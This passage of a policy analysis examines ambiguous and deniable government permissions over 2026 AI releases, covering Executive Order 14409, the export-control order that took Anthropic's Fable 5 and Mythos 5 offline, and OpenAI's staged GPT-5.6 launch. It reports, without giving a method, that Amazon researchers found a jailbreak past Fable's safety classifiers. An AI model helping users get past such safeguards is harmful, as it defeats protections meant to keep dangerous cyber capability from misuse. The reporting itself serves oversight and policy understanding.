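# Strategic ambiguity and deniable commitments in decisions on AI release and access

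## What an ambiguous permission is and why anyone would use one

In July 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that, according to a source familiar with the matter, the Trump administration had given OpenAI the green light to release its GPT-5.6 models widely. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

An ambiguous permission is an approval whose existence, terms or force the parties can later describe in different ways. Such approvals matter in AI policy because a handful of governments and companies control the most capable models and the chips that run them, and much of what they agree never becomes a statute, a licence or a contract. Such an approval is an informal permission if it affects what a company does but rests on no published legal act. The counterpart of informal permission is informal pressure, a government request that a company may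 legally refuse but expects to be worse off for refusing, perhaps because it will lose a contract or face a less friendly official the next time it needs something. Both are well suited to deniable commitments, which are promises, threats or permissions conveyed in a way that lets the giver later deny having given them.

Strategic ambiguity is a narrower idea. A government or company practises it when it deliberately leaves unclear what it will do, permit or forbid, to gain from other people's uncertainty. Intent is hard to establish because outsiders can mistake other causes of vagueness for a plan. An official may be vague because nobody has written the rule yet, or because a lawyer has warned against the word "approve". Two offices may disagree, and each may give the press its own version.

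### Four things that are easy to confuse

An unclear rule is public, but its readers disagree about what it requires. For example, the US executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI provides for "trusted partners", organisations that receive a model before the public does, but gives no criteria for who qualifies. Further guidance or a court ruling can clarify a rule like that.

A secret rule can be exact. Under the same order, US officials set a classified threshold of cyber capability, and a model above it becomes a "covered frontier model". Those officials know where the threshold lies, but a developer may not, and reading the order carefully won't reveal it. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that analysed the order for its clients in June 2026, warned that companies may be unable to tell in advance whether their models exceed the threshold. It added that the criteria will not go through the public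 comment that usually accompanies federal standard-setting.

When someone denies having given permission, the dispute is about the factual question of whether they gave it. That dispute would remain even if the surrounding law were public and clear.

A promise with an escape condition is different again, because anyone can read the exception. Suppose a developer promises to stop training a model above some level of danger, unless a competitor has already reached that level. Outsiders cannot know whether the developer will one day decide that the exception applies, and usually the developer alone makes that decision.

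These problems need different remedies. Publishing the cyber threshold would end the secrecy, but it wouldn't resolve a dispute over a permission that an official denies giving. A signed letter would settle whether the official said yes, but it would do little about a promise whose author also judges the exceptions. A single release can involve several of these problems at once, which is one reason press accounts of the same event differ so much.

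### Who decides, and what "access" means

The developer normally decides first, because it built the model and chooses when to offer it. A government can test the model, ask for a delay or issue a binding order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested GPT-5.6 before its wide release, according to Axios. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power and often sell other companies' models, can decline to carry a model or limit who can use it. Customers can decline to buy, sometimes because their own government prefers that they don't. Because any of these parties can refuse, one party's permission is seldom enough, and each can attribute the outcome to somebody else.

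"Access" covers a similar range of arrangements. In a public release, anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. In a staged release, the developer gives it to a few users first and to more later. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that OpenAI began GPT-5.6 with what it called a limited preview "for a small group of trusted partners". A developer can also stage a release by channel. Those partners could use the models only through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool Codex, with ChatGPT to follow, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

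Anyone who obtains enough advanced processors can train or run their own models, so a decision about access to chips is indirectly a decision about models that may not exist yet. The formal instrument for controlling this access is the export-control order, a legally binding US instruction that restricts the transfer of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. But a licence from the seller's government does not oblige the buyer's government to accept the chips.

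### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement about any of these decisions reaches more readers than the party it addresses. Here, "audience" means all of those readers: rival developers, foreign governments, regulators, courts, investors and the public. They have to judge how much of the statement to believe.

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker and doesn't commit them to anything. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such statements can still convey information, but that they don't generally lead people to an efficient outcome, as economists commonly assume. How much a listener can learn depends largely on what the speaker gains from being believed. Two friends who want to meet have no reason to lie about the place, while a man selling a doubtful car has a strong reason to praise it. An official who calls a process "voluntary" is somewhere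 between these cases. The government and the company may both want a smooth launch, but the official would have reason to choose that word even if a refusal would have brought trouble.

A costly signal is an act or statement that a party with different intentions or capabilities would find too costly to imitate. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways a state's leader can send one. She can sink costs by taking an action, usually illustrated by mobilising troops, whose costs arise at the outset and can't be recovered whatever happens next. Or she can tie her hands by making a public threat or promise, so that her domestic audience punishes her only if she fails to carry it out. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than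 sinking costs does.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, expands Fearon's distinction by asking whether a signal's cost falls now or later and whether it depends on what the signaller does next. Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands are two of the four resulting types. Quek adds installment costs, which the signaller must pay later whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a foreign military base, and reducible costs, which it pays now but can offset by keeping its word. In his experiments, reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low, while the other three types did so only when they were high. Quek also notes that most real signals combine types. Mobilising troops, for example, is a sunk cost, but it also puts a leader's reputation at stake unless it happens in perfect secrecy.

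CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these categories to AI in an October 2023 brief. It counts a public commitment to test models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as a sunk cost. This is reasonable, though a public commitment ties hands only if somebody can detect a breach and cares about it. Detecting a breach calls for verification, which means using evidence other than a party's own word to check whether it did what it said.

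In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public vow works only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than what even an aggressive government would expect to gain, and the gains from a decisive lead in AI might be enormous. Officials also leave office or change their minds, so an adversary might believe today's promise and still doubt that it will bind whoever holds power in five years. Patell and Guest are more hopeful where the adversary is already unsure of American capabilities and intentions, because a modest increase in its confidence may be enough to avert a preventive war.

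Ambiguity appeals to officials because it makes it easier to back down. An official who never used the word "approved" has nothing to withdraw if the model later does harm. The drawback is that the company has little to rely on if the official changes course.

Governments commonly want room to retreat, if Reiter (2025) is right. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, he argues that Cold War leaders mostly kept a way out of their commitments, because a binding one might drag them into the wrong war. By contrast, the economist Thomas Schelling and his successors described leaders as tying their own hands through alliance treaties, small garrisons whose deaths would force a wider intervention, and deliberate risks of accidental escalation. Reiter's cases concern wars, above all nuclear ones, where losing flexibility is far more dangerous than in a dispute over a software launch. Even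 so, his argument is a reason not to read a clever scheme into every vague statement.

### The veiled bribe

A speaker may avoid a firm promise in order to be able to back out later, but that does not explain why anyone would hint at something the hearer understands perfectly well. Pinker, Nowak and Lee address this question in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008) with the example of a driver stopped by a police officer for running a red light. The driver wants to offer a bribe but does not know whether the officer is corrupt. He can say nothing and take the ticket, or he can offer $50 outright, which a corrupt officer will accept and an honest one will punish with an arrest. He can also hint at a bribe by remarking that maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here.

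In the model, *q* is the share of honest officers, and *c*₀, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs to the driver of a bribe, a ticket and an arrest, with *c*₀ < *c*₁ < *c*₂. Suppose first that honest and corrupt officers are equally likely to act on a remark, and that this likelihood rises steadily as the remark becomes more direct. The driver then gains nothing by hinting. He should keep quiet if *q* is greater than (*c*₁ − *c*₀)/(*c*₂ − *c*₀), and make the plainest offer he can if it is smaller.

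The result changes when the two sorts of officer have different thresholds. A corrupt officer can act on a hint, but an honest officer needs a remark explicit enough to support a charge, because innocent drivers sometimes say things that sound like hints and a failed arrest could expose him to a complaint. If a remark falls between the two thresholds, a corrupt officer will accept it and an honest one will let it pass. The driver's expected cost is then *qc*₁ + (1 − *q*)*c*₀, which is lower than the cost of either silence or an open offer so long as both sorts of officer exist.

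Some invented figures make the difference visible. Keep the bribe at $50, and put the ticket at $200 and the arrest at $5,000.

| The driver | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Average cost if half are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| says nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| offers the bribe openly | $50 | $5,000 | $2,525 |
| hints | $50 | $200 | $125 |

With these figures, a driver who could not hint would find an open bribe worth trying only if fewer than about 3% of officers were honest. In *Rationales for indirect speech*, Lee and Pinker (2010) later called the driver a "strategic speaker", who seeks deniability because he cannot tell whether his hearer is cooperative or antagonistic.

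A government that wants a developer to hold back a model usually knows whom it is talking to, and the developer usually understands what it wants. Trouble could instead come from third parties who learn what was said. A court might ask which statute gave the official the power to approve anything, a competitor might demand the same treatment, and a foreign government might treat an approval as proof that the company acts for the state.

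Pinker and colleagues' second argument fits this situation better than the bribe does. They suggest that people speak as though a wider audience were listening. A hint is harder to repeat accurately than an explicit statement because its meaning depends on tone and circumstance. Deniability may therefore work on that wider audience even when everyone in the room understands the hint.

They also argue that a hint can leave both sides privately certain of a fact without making it common knowledge, which would require each to know it, to know that the other knows it, and so on without end. This allows the two sides to carry on with their old relationship. For example, a company and a government can go on describing themselves as voluntary collaborators if an official merely stops raising concerns, but they can hardly do so if the official writes "we approve this release".

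The theory concerns what speakers can gain from ambiguity, but there is some evidence that denying a misleading meaning may not reduce the blame they receive. In *Communication and deniability*, Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues (2023) gave 507 people recruited online one of four short stories in which a speaker leaves a listener with a false belief. In one, Tommy tells Thelma that he "went to the laundry room" when he had spent the afternoon with somebody else. Some readers learned that the speaker had a motive to mislead, and some saw him deny having meant what the listener understood. All of them rated how much they would blame him on a scale from one to six. A motive to mislead multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about 1.9. The denial made no statistically significant difference, whether or not the speaker had a motive.

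These stories were about private life, so the finding may not apply to a White House statement, but it suggests a limit to deniability. Deniability should protect a speaker best against people who need proof before they can act, such as a judge or the honest officer in the model. Rivals, investors and voters can form an opinion without proof by considering the speaker's motives.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

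The July dispute stems from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. Most of the order concerns defending government networks and critical infrastructure. Section 3 covers the release of advanced models. It gave officials led by the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security until 1 August to set up two things.

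One is the classified benchmarking process, in which officials are to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, makes that determination in consultation with other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

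The other is a voluntary framework, which officials are to design together with developers. Through it a developer can:

- ask whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that will have early access.

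The order's 30-day period comes before release to the other trusted partners, and public release comes later still. This is easy to misread. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, described the order as providing for access 30 days before public release. Because the order doesn't limit how long the partners-only stage may last, a developer could follow the framework exactly and still not know when to expect the government to be content with a general launch.

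Joint selection of partners is also awkward because early access to a powerful model is valuable. Ropes & Gray noted that the choice of partners could amount to a tiered system in which some companies get the best models sooner. The text leaves a developer free to ignore the government's preferred partners, but it doesn't show whether informal pressure would make the developer feel obliged to accept them.

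Clause 3(c) matters most for the dispute over permission. It bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models.

This wording governs only the interpretation of section 3, and it concerns what that section authorises. It does not ban licensing. Two published readings are broader: Axios's account of the White House position has the order barring any mandatory licensing or preclearance, and Ropes & Gray wrote that the order disclaims any such authority. Similarly, if one paragraph of a lease ends with the words "nothing in this paragraph entitles the tenant to use the yard", the tenant may still use the yard if another paragraph lets him. A ban would read more like "no agency shall require a licence for the release of an AI model".

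Section 5 supports the narrow reading. It provides that the order does not impair a department or agency's legal authority, so any power to restrict technology under another statute is as strong after 2 June as before. It also provides that the order creates no right that a party could enforce against the United States. A developer that believed officials had imposed a de facto licence would therefore need another legal ground to sue.

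The White House official may still have been right that OpenAI needed no permission in July. That depends on whether any other law required permission, which clause 3(c) does not determine.

The clause still has some effect. Officials cannot cite section 3 as the source of a licensing power, and companies can quote the President's own order to anyone who tries. An openly declared licensing scheme would therefore embarrass the administration, which makes the clause a weak instance of tied hands. But the embarrassment arises only when officials acknowledge that a requirement is mandatory. It does not arise when they make a request that a company treats as an instruction, so officials who want to influence a release have a reason to stick to requests and avoid the language of approval. Ropes & Gray expected roughly this kind of pressure, observing that voluntary frameworks with wide participation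 tend to become expected practice and that companies that stay out may suffer for it.

The government did not need to be so cautious outside section 3. Axios reported that in the same month as the order, the Commerce Department banned foreigners from accessing Mythos and Fable, two models made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which in effect forced the models off the market.

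## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a binding order with unclear conditions

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. The company thought the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release generally, so it gave access only to selected technology and security firms, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Later that month it proposed giving more organisations access, and the White House objected.

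Press accounts of that plan differ in their numbers. *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), an AFP story in The Star, describes an expansion "to 120 companies", which a reader could take to mean 120 new ones. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported a plan to add roughly 70 companies and organisations, for a total of about 120, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026).

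The objection was informal pressure. An administration official who would not be named confirmed it to Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Edge Singapore. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the Journal had attributed the objection to a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that it was talking to the government about adding partners.

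According to Financial News (2026), White House officials later told the Washington Post that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations submitted by Anthropic. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given about 50 more access. When it had still not named them several days later, officials began to consider export controls. Neither side has pointed to a published rule that required Anthropic to submit the list. The approval was therefore informal, and it left unclear whether Anthropic could add a partner without asking again.

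Officials also suspected one partner, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing Wired, identifies the company as SK Telecom and reports that the White House ordered Anthropic to cut off the carrier's access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it threatened export controls over this partner, while a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic revoked the access without any such threat.

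### Approved, or merely not opposed

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and the public got Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. Those safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin of safety.

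US officials and the UK's AI Security Institute had both tested Fable before the launch, but accounts differ on whether the US officials then approved its release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy the model, according to Axios, and a person close to the company told Reuters the same in a report Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic made the weaker claim that the company had notified the government several times and the government did not object. A company that gives notice and hears no objection may well think it has approval, even though the officials who kept quiet may not think they approved anything.

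Administration officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409. The order was a week old when Fable was released, its review framework wasn't due until August, and clause 3(c) rules out reading that framework as mandatory preclearance. It is hard to tell what honouring the order would have required beyond the testing already done.

### From Amazon's warning to the order

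Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak for Fable (a way past its safeguards) and told Anthropic about it. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. A person familiar with Amazon's side told Politico that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

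Accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June, conflict. In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico report, officials describe three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross urged him to withdraw Fable voluntarily. He argued that the bypass was narrow, asked for more time and information, and promised nothing. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic denied that officials had begged or asked the company to cooperate, and said it was given 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat.

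The two versions differ on tone and choice, but in both, officials already wanted the models offline before they had issued any legal order, and Anthropic did not comply. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official who said that Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the order would in effect take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

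### What the order forbade

Lutnick's letter was an export-control order that required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement also covered "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

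Under the order's terms, Americans could have kept using both models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its other models stayed available. If the official's account of Lutnick's call is right, the Commerce Department used a ban on foreign access to bring about a general recall.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, identifies two legal powers behind the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence, where the department sees an unacceptable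 risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia will obtain an item. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed letter". An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before.

These powers probably don't reach that far. A customer who sends questions to a model on a company's servers doesn't receive a copy of the model. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Anthropic complied with the order and argued about whether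 it was justified.

### The reasons officials gave

In the letter, Lutnick named a type of danger, the use of the models by foreign military intelligence, but gave no facts showing that this was likely. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received no specifics in writing and only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Other reasons reached the public through social media and anonymous briefings. Albergotti reported in Semafor that the order stemmed partly from a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026).

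| Reason | Who gave it | Reply from Anthropic or people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign military intelligence might use the models | Lutnick, in the letter of 12 June | The letter gave no specific details |
| Users could get past Fable's safeguards | David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, on X; unnamed officials to Politico | The bypass was narrow, and other models could do the same work |
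| A group or partner with suspected Chinese ties had access to Mythos | An unnamed person to Albergotti; White House officials to the Washington Post | Officials did not raise this in the talks about the order |
| Anthropic did not take the warning seriously | Unnamed officials and people who knew their thinking, to Axios and Politico | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |

These reasons call for different remedies. A better classifier would address the jailbreak but not a suspect partner, whose access Anthropic had already revoked. If the worry was foreign military intelligence in general, it is not obvious that anything short of denying foreigners access to the models would resolve it.

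Legal caution may explain the mismatch. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users, not weak safeguards, so his lawyers had good reason to cite the danger of military-intelligence use in writing, regardless of what had alarmed the officials on the phone. Different offices may also have had different worries. Some observers suspected retaliation, because in March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection.

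In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from the department's own evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. He confirmed that the decision had not gone through interagency review and argued that an is-informed letter doesn't need one.

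### Did the weakness justify a recall?

The government could draw much of its case for acting fast from Anthropic. The company had held back Mythos in April because of the harm it could do if misused, and Amodei had compared the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb, according to a senior White House official. Fable made a newer model of the same class available to the public, so its safety depended on the safeguards, and Amazon had just shown a way around one of them. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". If they were right, each hour of delay gave attackers more time, whereas acting on a mistaken finding would mean some weeks of lost service for Anthropic and its customers, which is expensive but recoverable.

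Many security specialists thought the government had misunderstood the issue. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter opposing the restrictions. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported over 40 signatories by Sunday evening, and *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that other leading models had the same issue and that the restrictions would hurt defenders more than attackers. Stamos added that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research.

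Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. She read it and concluded that the researchers had found flaws by asking the sort of question any defender would ask. Luta Security recalls in its post that in 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among governments, added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Moussouris served on the expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions.

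The number of signatures is weak evidence because, as Moussouris acknowledged, her colleagues hadn't yet read the report. The letter also went further than Anthropic would. Hendrix, interviewing Stamos for Tech Policy Press, summarised the letter as arguing that Mythos-class models are quite good but not uniquely good at finding and weaponising vulnerabilities. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at this than any other model.

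The narrower claim, that Amazon's technique had unlocked no unusual capability, has better support. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to those models could check it.

An administration official had given Axios a partial answer just before the letter circulated, saying that officials did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A gap in Fable's safeguards might therefore matter more than identical behaviour from a weaker model, because the capabilities behind the gap are more dangerous. But the official's answer doesn't show that Amazon's researchers had reached those capabilities, and Anthropic denies that they had.

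The remaining disagreement is over whether a narrow jailbreak is a sign that a broad one will follow. Anthropic conceded in its June statement that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. That helps the government's case, but the concession applied to every developer's models, and Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new releases.

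### How Anthropic could get the order lifted

Lutnick explained in his letter how to apply for a licence, but press accounts of the letter mention no standard that an application had to meet. The clearest public guidance came from Sacks, who no longer held the White House post. He wrote on 13 June that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue, after which it would lift the control. So Anthropic knew roughly what the government wanted, but not how good a fix had to be.

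Complete resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, without it, the solution might be an attitude fix that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". Engineers can't test whether a classifier meets that condition.

Politico's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, and that a senior White House official expected a resolution to take longer than a few days. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem. CAISI and the NSA replied that its changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more. Anthropic seems to have learned part of the standard from this rejection. The agency heads then gradually changed their minds.

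Outsiders knew even less. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Sam Liccardo's office, records that on 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for his legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria.

Most of the evidence suggests that the vagueness was improvised rather than deliberate. Axios' sources described a government that was struggling to keep up with the technology and hastily used a blunt instrument. The agencies appear to have decided what they would accept only as the talks went on. Still, a company that doesn't know the conditions for release has a reason to offer more than the minimum, and officials could have benefited from that without planning it.

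Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable stayed under the ban. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. The selection of Mythos users, which had been discussed privately in April, was now part of a legal document that he alone could change. On the same day, OpenAI announced a limited release of its own at the government's request.

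Lutnick fully withdrew the 12 June controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. He wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", CyberScoop reported. The word "approve" is striking because a White House official insisted in July that OpenAI neither needed nor received permission for GPT-5.6.

### The terms Anthropic accepted

According to Reuters' account of the 30 June letter, relayed by DW, Lutnick cited three commitments by Anthropic as background to the withdrawal. The company would look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity.

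Anthropic's own announcement that day was longer. It had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless coding requests. It also listed four commitments:

- to give designated government partners earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards;
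- to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports before publication;
- to set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic described these as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so readers can't tell from the announcement which of them the government had required. Most are also vague. For example, Anthropic promised a "significant" amount of computing power without giving a figure, and didn't specify who decides whether a model materially advances capabilities.

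Anthropic wrote in the announcement that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought so highly of the old safeguards, it is unclear why Anthropic needed to change them. Perhaps they judged the safeguards strong overall but still wanted this one gap closed, or perhaps their view counted for less than that of more senior officials.

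The government still had a say over Mythos 5 after the withdrawal. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the model, but the company wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. This was much the same informal arrangement as in the spring, except that both sides now knew what the government might do if cooperation broke down.

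The government cannot deny giving the order, because Lutnick signed it and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Its conditions are less clear, and the question remains open because Lutnick warned on 30 June that the department could bring the restrictions back. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the pathway in the June executive order. Although that pathway is voluntary, a developer that ignores it can therefore expect restrictions. Yet Anthropic had submitted Fable for government testing before launch and still had to withdraw it three days after launch.

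## GPT-5.6: a release the White House says it never approved

While Anthropic was negotiating for Fable's return, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, a family of three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, in the middle; and Luna, the cheapest. No export-control order ever covered them, but OpenAI kept them from the general public for 13 days because the government asked it to. It then released them, and the people involved disagreed about whether the government had approved the release.

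### From the request to the launch

OpenAI seemed content with Executive Order 14409 at first. In early June, OpenAI executive Chris Lehane told Politico that the company was pleased with the order but would press President Trump to hand the evaluations to CAISI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On Monday 22 June, the company updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity model that rivals Mythos. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that OpenAI met far less political resistance than Anthropic had.

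On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this, two people familiar with the matter told The Information, a technology news site. One of them said Altman had called the limited start the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. Altman also discussed the model that day with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

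On Thursday 25 June Altman sent his staff a memo. The government, he wrote, would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", and he hoped for a more general release a "couple of weeks later". The Information published the story that day. Axios' source then identified two White House offices behind the request, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. (In April, officials had objected to wider access to Mythos, but Anthropic's partners already had that model.)

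OpenAI declined to comment that day, according to the first version of Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). A White House official told CNN that the administration continued "to collaborate with frontier AI labs", without confirming or denying the request.

OpenAI confirmed it on Friday 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) but did not name the first customers. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, put their number at 20 and reported that some could use the models through Bedrock, an Amazon software platform. Wired's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to add more customers the following week, including some international partners. It is unclear how many it added. On 8 July, The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026) still reported about 20 customers.

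Meanwhile, CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the green light. OpenAI announced late that night that it would launch on Thursday, and a White House official disputed that the government had approved anything. The public launch went ahead on 9 July, two weeks after Altman's memo and about when he had told staff to expect it, so either the talks went to plan or the two sides had a rough timetable from the start.

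*Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune, covers Altman's CNBC interview on launch day. He described a "collaborative back and forth" with top officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made "many changes". He did not say what the changes were, so they could have concerned the models, their safeguards or the launch plan. Anthropic had described its new classifier and published a figure for how often it worked. Without similar detail from OpenAI, outsiders can't tell whether the talks made GPT-5.6 safer or only made officials more comfortable with it.

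### Why officials picked this model

Axios' source said the request was made because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that this was what happened with "models of that caliber". A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both considered it "on par" with Mythos. Another developer would struggle to apply this as a rule, because GPT-5.5-Cyber also rivalled Mythos and OpenAI had updated it only days earlier without any visible objection. Officials may have worried less about that model because OpenAI was aiming it at security companies and researchers, but this is a guess.

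In OpenAI's own tests, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while producing only about a third as much text. However, in evaluations involving the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and components of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore judged that the model fell short of the "Critical" cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for grading dangerous capabilities.

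The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected people to confuse the ability to reproduce one of Mythos's findings with the abilities that only Mythos had. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he guessed that the new model would be good but "not be that Mythos-like". The classified threshold in the June order might have settled the question, but officials had until August to set it, so there may have been no official threshold in June.

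If officials also held back OpenAI's model, hostility to Anthropic probably wasn't their main motive in the earlier case, as Mowshowitz noted with some relief. They may still have treated the two companies unequally, since OpenAI received a request and Anthropic a binding order.

### "Approving", "shared" and "feedback"

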